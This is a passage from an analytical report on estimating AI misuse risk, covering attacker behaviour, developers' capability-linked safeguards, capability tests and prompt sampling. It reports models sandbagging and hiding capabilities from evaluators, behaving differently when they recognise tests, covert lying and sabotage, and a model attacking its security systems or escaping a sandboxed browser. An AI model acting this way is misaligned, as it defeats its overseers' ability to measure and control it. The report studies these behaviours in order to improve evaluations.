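Another attacker might choose whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, but so would a random ranking if the attacker followed it. Published tests of AI models could have either effect. A table showing which model refuses the fewest hacking requests might send attackers to that model, while a convincing account of a developer's monitoring might deter them.

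Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so it seems that he would choose B and that the defender should prepare for it.

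But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work. If he can find out only about B, he will switch to A whenever he learns that B would fail. If he can find out about both, he will attack only when he knows he will succeed (the example assumes that he prefers A if both would work). The best defence depends on what he can find out in advance.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, defending against B only | Expected deaths, defending against both |
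|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When defenders don't know what attackers can learn, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means defending against both attacks, which limits expected deaths to 144,000.

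They also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, since an attacker who learns that neither attack will work will not attack. In their figures, however, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.60 to 0.72, even though the chance of any attack falls from 1 to 0.72. People who misuse AI can often get this information easily, for example by trying a model's attack code on their own copy of the target software. A drop in real attempts might then mean only that attackers have become more selective.

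Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical history in which attack A has succeeded four times as often as attack B, then separate the attackers by skill.

| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

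Attack B is about twice as likely to succeed for either group. Attack A looks more dangerous overall only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A and push attackers towards the attack that works better. Logs of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if skilled hackers preferred one company's model.

### How far probabilistic methods survive the criticism

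Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell and colleagues defended the threat formula. In the passages Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of risk. They also argue that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, in fundamentally the same way for terrorists as for earthquakes or machines. Ezell later replied in a letter, which Brown and Cox also quote, that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale.

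The point about analysts is sound but limited. A defender can treat the attacker's knowledge as one more uncertain quantity. If the three rows in the table of expected deaths are equally likely, defending against B alone leads to an average of 194,000 deaths, and defending against both leads to 136,000. An ordinary calculation of expected deaths therefore leads to the same recommendation that Brown and Cox make. The failure came from a model that left out the attacker's research, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can often include it.

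They answer that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they lack. Someone who has never thought of a way to test attack A in advance won't put that row in the table. The letter, as quoted, also doesn't deal with attackers who read the estimate. To handle them, an analyst would have to predict how they will react to the estimate. Cox had proposed something similar, with models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

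Each side is partly right about toy examples. One counterexample refutes the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but it can't show how often real rankings are wrong.

Ezell also pointed to an American military system for predicting political crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation by Sean O'Brien, which found that simple models could come close to those standards mainly by assuming that existing conflicts would continue. Such models miss every new outbreak. A forecast of AI misuse that extended last year's rate of attacks would have the same weakness, because a new capability matters most when it leads to attacks that weren't happening before.

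### When capability attracts attackers

A more capable model gives attackers a better return on their effort. If a new model doubles an attacker's chance of success and nothing else changes, the expected number of successful attacks doubles. If it also triples the number of attempts, successful attacks rise sixfold. An estimate that holds attempts at their old level would be too low by a factor of three. (The section on cyberattack and safeguard models covers calculations in which the number of attackers varies with capability.)

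Attacks may increase suddenly. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a minimum he has set. If many people have set similar minimums, a small improvement in a model could lead them all to attack at once, after a quiet period that gave no warning.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI predicted that attackers would increasingly use AI for attacks of unprecedented speed and scale as capabilities spread. OpenAI made the prediction while expanding Daybreak, its programme for giving approved defenders access to advanced cyber tools, so the prediction is weaker evidence than a count of attackers would be.

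Attempts to misuse one model can increase without the total increasing, because attackers can switch models. RAND noted that terrorists might respond to stronger defences in New York by choosing less protected places. Similarly, criminals may abandon one chatbot for a better one. Triggering then rises for the new model and falls for the old one, and the only extra harm is what the new model enables beyond what the old one did.

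### Safeguards that follow a capability finding

Developers can have the opposite effect from attackers, making triggering less likely as capability grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of the dice.

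Several companies have committed in advance to safeguards that depend on what their models can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary. One of his examples of X is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Keeping such a commitment makes P(T | C) lower than it would otherwise be, because the developer strengthens its safeguards when it finds the capability.

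OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to qualify is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Among other things, the model had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer.

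OpenAI then restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with approved defenders to follow. It also trained the model to refuse more often. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through this layer fell nearly fivefold. Filters and monitoring may stop some of the remaining requests, but an attacker's new jailbreak may succeed more often than those in the test set.

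Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safety work also covered unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The more capable model was therefore less likely to take unauthorised actions, at least in a simulation its developer designed.

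Access to OpenAI's cyber models has since widened. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which it described as better than Astra at most cyber tasks, to a limited number of security customers. These customers face extra identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to its cyber models. Each organisation adds accounts that somebody could steal or misuse, so an estimate of triggering made in September would need revising by November.

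Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, loosening the link between a model's capabilities and the company's required response. Under a 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

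Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still matches protections to capabilities. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to keep filters, access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. But the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally because, if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

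Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a project to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme do. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

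An estimator should treat the developer's response as uncertain and state which safeguards an estimate of P(T | C) assumes. If a high estimate persuades a developer to add protections and no attack follows, the estimate may still have been right for the model before they were added.

### Missed capabilities and open weights

An example with invented figures shows how much undetected capabilities can matter. Suppose the probability that someone seriously tries to misuse a model within a year is 0.4 if the model is weak and 0.8 if it is capable. Ordinary safeguards fail against such an attempt with probability 0.5. Strengthened safeguards fail with probability 0.05, but the developer introduces them only after detecting the capability.

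| Model on the developer's servers | Chance of an attempt | Chance the safeguards fail | Chance of triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Capable, detected | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Capable, undetected | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

If the developer detects 80% of dangerous capabilities, P(T | C) is (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.40), or about 0.11. That is lower than the 0.20 for a weak model, so the dependence is negative. Yet the undetected cases supply more than two-thirds of the 0.11, and even perfect safeguards on the detected ones would only bring it down to 0.08. If the developer detects fewer than about 56% of dangerous capabilities, the dependence turns positive. (Attackers may overlook the capability as well, in which case 0.8 is too high for the undetected row.)

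The detection rate matters as much as the quality of the safeguards, and it may be falling. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. (The section on capability tests covers how much a failed test proves.) Developers can compensate by acting before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI paused some work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it believed the model was below the threshold.

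Releasing a model's weights removes most of the developer's influence, because the safeguards then fail with probability close to 1 whether or not the developer knew about the capability. With the same chances of an attempt, the probability of triggering rises to about 0.8 for a capable model and 0.4 for a weak one. The dependence between capability and triggering is positive because the only remaining effect is that capable models attract more attempts. The developer can still test the model before release and withhold the weights, but it can't take them back later. Theft of the weights has the same result, which is why Karnofsky includes strong protection of model weights among the measures that an if-then commitment might require.

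One company's restrictions may also do little if attackers can get a similar capability elsewhere. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If those models are good enough for the attack, restricting Astra makes it less likely that someone triggers Astra's capability, but the attack remains almost as likely.

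## Capability tests: what a failed test says about whether a capability exists

Developers detect dangerous capabilities mostly by testing for them. If testers elicit the capability, P(C) rises to nearly 1. If they fail, P(C) should fall by an amount that depends on how likely they were to succeed with a model that had the capability.

### Where estimates of P(C) come from

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But experts write these questions in technical language, and a beginner might not know what to ask or might miss a wrong answer. Scores can also overstate or understate what a model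 can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised the answers, and that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompt the testers chose.

Expert red-teamers can change their approach as they learn how the model responds, but a failure is still much weaker evidence than a success.

Testers can go further and train the model on examples of the task (fine-tuning), so that refusals and bad habits no longer hide what it can do. This comes closest to the worst case for an open-weight model. But training may teach the model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or from software that turns it into an agent.

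Human trials compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. They are slow and expensive, but they measure whether somebody can turn the model's answers into a result.

### Updating P(C) after a negative test

The detection rate, d, is the probability that a test brings out the capability if it is there. If the test never gives a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a negative result:

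**P(C | negative) = P(C) × (1 − d) / [P(C) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(C)]**

In the hospital example, P(C) was 0.3. Out of 1,000 models with that same probability, we would expect 300 to have the capability and 700 not to. A test that detects the capability 80% of the time would find it in 240 models and miss it in 60. Together with the 700 models that lack the capability, that makes 760 negative results, of which 60 are wrong, so a model that fails the test still has about an 8% chance of having the capability. If the test detects the capability only half the time, it misses 150 models, and the chance rises to 150 out of 850, or about 18%.

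| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

False positives weaken a negative result, because fewer of the models without the capability then test negative. If the test that detects the capability in 80% of models that have it also gave a positive result for 40% of models that don't, a negative result would lower the probability of the capability from 30% to 12.5%, rather than to 8%. If the test gave positive results equally often for both kinds of model, the probability would stay at 30%.

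Repeating a test helps only if the second test can detect a capability that the first one missed. If two tests each detect 80% of capable models and their misses are independent, failing both lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 30% to 1.7%. If both tests use the same prompting method and miss the same models, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 8%.

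These figures fall far short of what some safety arguments need. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause catastrophe. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how later improvements might add to the model's abilities. The sketch treats as unacceptable a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To lower P(C) from 30% to that level by itself, a test could miss no more than about 1 in 4 million capable models. No test of a language model has been shown to have a miss rate close to that. The sketch is only an illustration, though, and a real case could also count the low probability of a trigger.

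### Experiments with hidden capabilities

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models that are known to have a capability but don't show it. Natural examples are rare, so they make their own.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full performance without it. On tasks that needed a long answer, such as writing code, training on one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, no number of examples the researchers tried restored full performance. This is a serious limitation because nobody may be able to write good examples of a task that the model does better than any human.

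Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation methods on harder cases in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They reported success on code generation only with fine-tuning, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). The later paper's method, which intervenes on a model's internal activity, recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two versions of one model from the 2025 study, but only 44% in a different model.

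In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared four models' internal activity when they answered honestly and when they underperformed. The researchers then switched off the few components whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of components at random, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the method needs recordings of the same model in both conditions, which an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is underperforming may not have.

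In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test without that advantage, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two teams of three or four people took part. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests), and the other had to work out which models were sandbagging.

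At first, the evaluators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models, although the rules of the game probably encouraged them to exaggerate. The only model they were confident about deploying was one of the two sandbaggers. One of the innocent models was in effect a copy of the small model they already had as a trusted reference, and they still found its behaviour suspicious.

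They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train on up to 16 worked examples. Their score rose to two out of five. They caught the sandbagger they had recommended, but withdrew a correct accusation against the other because they ran out of time to train it on the relevant task. Later analysis showed that training on one correct example would have restored both sandbaggers' full performance.

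Training was less good at distinguishing sandbagging models from those that weren't sandbagging. It raised the score of one model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 percentage points on hard science questions. It raised one sandbagging model's score on hacking exercises by about 35 points, although sandbagging had lowered that score by only 13. An assessor who wants to know the most a model can do may not mind this, because overstating a dangerous capability is safer than understating it. It matters more to someone who has to decide whether a model deliberately underperformed.

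The newest experiment is the least encouraging. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, started with a model that found about 71% of a set of hard-to-spot security flaws in computer code. A weaker model, standing in for the human overseer, found about 8%. They trained versions of the stronger model to withhold the hard flaws, and tried seven ways of getting them back. Four of the seven show the pattern:

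| Elicitation method | Original model | Password-locked version | Most resistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questions from the weaker model | 76% | 39% | 0% |
| Training on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Brief training on the weaker model's answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

Each percentage is the share of hard flaws that a model reported. In its private reasoning, which the evaluators could not see, the most resistant version still identified the flaws about as often as the original did, so it still had the ability.

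Training also damaged the original model, which was not withholding any ability, and cut its score from 71% to 32% or less. A low score after training can therefore mean that the model never had the ability, is still withholding it, or was damaged by the training. Finke and colleagues prepared their model with the evaluators' methods in mind, and much longer training eventually raised its score to 40%. Better methods might do more, so the result is evidence about these seven methods, not about what any evaluator could achieve.

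Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) proposes the same check for language models, which would be useful because it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. However, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which small models instructed to underperform did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 cases. One of them followed the instruction by favouring certain answer positions regardless of the question. A chance-level score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the capability.

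None of this gives an assessor a value for d. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five in the contest and five in a practice round) and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate detection rates. The experiments do indicate that prompting alone is unreliable against a model trained to underperform, and that training on good examples of the task itself works much better when such examples exist.

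Even rare concealment changes how a negative result should affect a risk estimate. Suppose that 1 capable model in 10 conceals the capability by underperforming on tests, and that a test detects the capability in 10% of these models and 80% of other capable models. The overall detection rate is 73%, and a negative result lowers P(C) from 30% to about 10%, slightly above the 8% it would reach without concealment. But concealing models make up a third of the capable models that test negative, compared with a tenth of all capable models. If they conceal the capability because they are misaligned, a negative result also makes loss of control more likely given that the capability exists, so the estimate of P(T | C) needs to rise as P(C) falls.

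### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently under test only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use, and models are getting better at noticing such differences. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run aimed only to improve capabilities, with no safety training that could have caused the rise.

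In experiments with OpenAI's o3 model, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions such as lying and sabotage. These experiments tested propensity (the section on experiments with models and agents covers unprompted harmful actions), so they don't establish that a model will hide a skill whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research also found that the models often guessed an evaluation's purpose wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed right.

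A negative result is weaker evidence that a capability is absent if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a test has an 80% detection rate and, as a worst case, the model never shows the capability in a test it recognises. If it recognises 2.0% of whole tests, the detection rate drops to 78%, and a negative result lowers P(C) from 30% to 8.5%. If it recognises 20.6% of them, the detection rate drops to 64%, and a negative result lowers P(C) only to 13.5%.

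The loss is smaller if the model recognises only some of the attempts within a test. Suppose the testers make 20 attempts, each with an 8% chance of eliciting the capability, and need only one success. They then have an 81% chance of detecting it. Losing a random 20.6% of the attempts to recognition lowers that to 73%. But recognition probably isn't random. A request for help with a weapon may look more like a test than a request for help with a spreadsheet, in which case the model would recognise the attempts that matter most.

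The 20.6% figure also comes from one training run and leaves out any awareness that the model didn't write down, so it shouldn't be treated as the rate for language models in general. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured awareness in open models in six ways and found that the results were only weakly correlated. A model that seldom mentions being tested may still internally represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. To learn how awareness affects d, an assessor has to measure its effect on the capability test itself, for example by rewriting the same tasks to look like ordinary use and comparing the scores.

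### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with dangerous biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, which suits an estimate of C because C leaves safeguards out.

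The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The secondary results, however, suggest that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success.

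So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate actually observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Those percentages can serve as detection rates. Suppose the prior probability of C is 30%. If C means that the models triple a novice's odds, a null result lowers that probability to about 10%. If C means that they at least double the odds, the same result lowers it to 22%. These estimates use only the fact that the difference was not significant. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect.

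The trial also tested participants' skill at getting help. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although much of the work required judging by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so extra use alone probably wouldn't have changed the result. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials.

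The result covers the models that people used that summer, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. C has to be estimated again for a newer model, and the trial is evidence about it only to the extent that earlier failures predict later ones. Some of those failures look fixable. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology software has since reduced such errors. They also expect novices to get better at using AI and advise against reading the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

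Suppose assessors accept the 10% estimate for the 2025 models, and think there is a 25% chance that a later generation has gained the ability if the earlier one lacked it. For the later models, P(C) is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.25), or about 33%, which is slightly higher than their 30% estimate before the trial.

### Can capability be separated from triggering at all?

In the formula, C is a property of the model, but testers see only what the model does with a particular prompt and set of tools. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore distinguish between exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like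 a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

This definition deliberately excludes abilities that further training could easily bring out, although they count when anyone can download the model's weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise says that frontier systems' capabilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools.

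Capability (C) and triggering (T) seem inseparable, because whether the capability exists depends on how hard somebody tries to bring it out, and an attacker's effort to bring it out is also part of triggering. On this view, P(C) and P(T | C) measure the same thing.

The objection is right that P(C) means nothing until the assessor says how much effort it assumes. But the assessor can set a limit on effort in advance, and the model then either produces the result within that limit or doesn't, regardless of what attackers later do. Taylor and colleagues set their limit in person-hours and worked examples. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus further training with over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

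Both factors then need to use the same limit on effort. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a weekend of prompting would bring out the capability, and a further 0.2 probability that it would take specialists months of work. The probability that someone triggers the capability within the year is 0.5 if a weekend is enough and 0.05 if it takes months. The joint probability of capability and triggering is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.06.

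An assessor who counts a capability as existing if it can be brought out with up to months of work gets P(C) = 0.3 and P(T | C) = 0.2, and the product is again 0.06. An assessor who counts only what a weekend's work can bring out gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and has to add the remaining 0.01 separately for harm from capabilities that take longer to bring out. The serious mistake is to multiply the 0.3 from specialists' tests by the 0.5 from casual users, which gives 0.15, two and a half times the correct figure.

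An estimate of P(C) for a stated amount of effort also needs a date, because a weekend's work achieves more after somebody publishes a better jailbreak or better tools.

### Using one set of prompts for both factors

The two estimates can still share an error if they come from the same prompts. Suppose a team writes 200 prompts, and none of them elicits the capability from a new model. The team believes the set detects the capability 80% of the time, so it lowers P(C) from 30% to 8%. It also runs the prompts on an older model that certainly has the capability, and sets P(T | C) to 0.1 based on the share that work. The product is about 0.008.

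Suppose the prompts are worse than the team thinks and would detect the capability only half the time, so P(C) should be 18%. Real attackers write prompts that work twice as often, so P(T | C) should be 0.2. The correct product is about 0.035, more than four times the team's figure. The team's estimate of each factor was about half the correct value, but the same weak prompts caused both errors, so they compounded.

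By contrast, if prompts contain part of the answer, like the dictionary in the translation example, the model will seem to have an ability that the prompts supplied. The team will also overestimate how often ordinary users could bring out that ability.

The two factors need different prompts. For P(C), testers want the strongest prompts that the stated effort allows, even if few attackers would think of them. For P(T | C), they want prompts in the proportions that real users would send, including clumsy ones (the section on prompt sampling covers this). Having different people write the two sets would reduce the chance of a shared blind spot. If the same people have to write both, each run of a simulation can draw one value for the quality of their prompts and use it in both factors, as nuclear analysts do with a shared failure rate.

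## Prompt sampling: estimating how often a harmful output will be triggered

Even when test prompts resemble the ones people will send, testers have to use a few hundred or a few thousand of them to estimate how often a harmful output will occur across millions of prompts.

### Why a thousand prompts are too few

Suppose 1 in 100,000 prompts gets a harmful answer from a model. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of producing no harmful answers. If users then send ten million prompts of the same kind, about 100 will get a harmful answer.

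A test that finds no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts rules out high rates. If more than 3 prompts in 1,000 got a harmful answer, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none. But the test can barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion, and people query language models billions of times a day.

Testers lose more information if they look at only one answer to each prompt. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without jailbreaks. When the models always picked the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With randomness turned on and 10,000 answers taken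 per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The rate for the safest of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request, even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests this judge was more accurate than that, but it may still have flagged some harmless answers.

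### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

A prompt that fails once may still have some chance of working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that chance to forecast what will happen with far more prompts than anyone has tested. Their starting point is the elicitation probability, the fraction of sampled outputs to one fixed prompt that show a specified behaviour. From it they define three measures for a set of n prompts:

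- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if each prompt gets one answer. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.001, the worst-query risk is only 0.001 and no prompt comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.63 and the other 999 never worked. The developer could fix the second problem by blocking that one prompt, but blocking any single prompt in the first case would barely reduce the risk.

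### Extrapolating from the largest values

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will probably contain some that are higher still. Jones and colleagues forecast these with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the sample's own distribution looks like. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a score calculated from each elicitation probability p:

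**score = −ln(−ln p)**

Near the top of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The forecaster fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Under this fit, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. At these thresholds −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so it falls by a third when the prompts are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, −ln p will be 6.1 for the top 0.01% and 4.1 for the top 0.001%, which gives forecast probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. Someone who sends 100,000 prompts should therefore expect the best one to work nearly 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the best prompt in the test.

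The probability rises a hundredfold in the first step, about 22-fold in the second and about 8-fold in the third. If it had kept rising a hundredfold at each step, it would have reached 1 at the top 0.001% and then exceeded 1, which is impossible. Taking the logarithm twice keeps the estimate from exceeding 1.

The same line gives the other two measures. About 1 prompt in 51,000 would produce the harmful output more than 1% of the time. If users sent 100,000 prompts once each, the aggregate risk would be a little over 10%. Most of that risk would come from the many prompts less effective than the best one. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful output.

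A forecast like this is sensitive to the few values it is based on. The next table shows how the forecast changes if the figure for the top 0.1% is about three times lower or higher.

| Prompts | Forecast if the top 0.1% reach 3 × 10⁻⁵ | If they reach 10⁻⁴ | If they reach 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.061 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
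| Top 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Fitting the line to ten values instead of two reduces the problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts are in the test. Their argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution also relies partly on an analogy with how a model's errors shrink as training increases. The method's record in their experiments is a better reason to trust it.

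### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts seeking information about it, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. They discarded prompts that contained the key part of the answer and ran the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all from 2024. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

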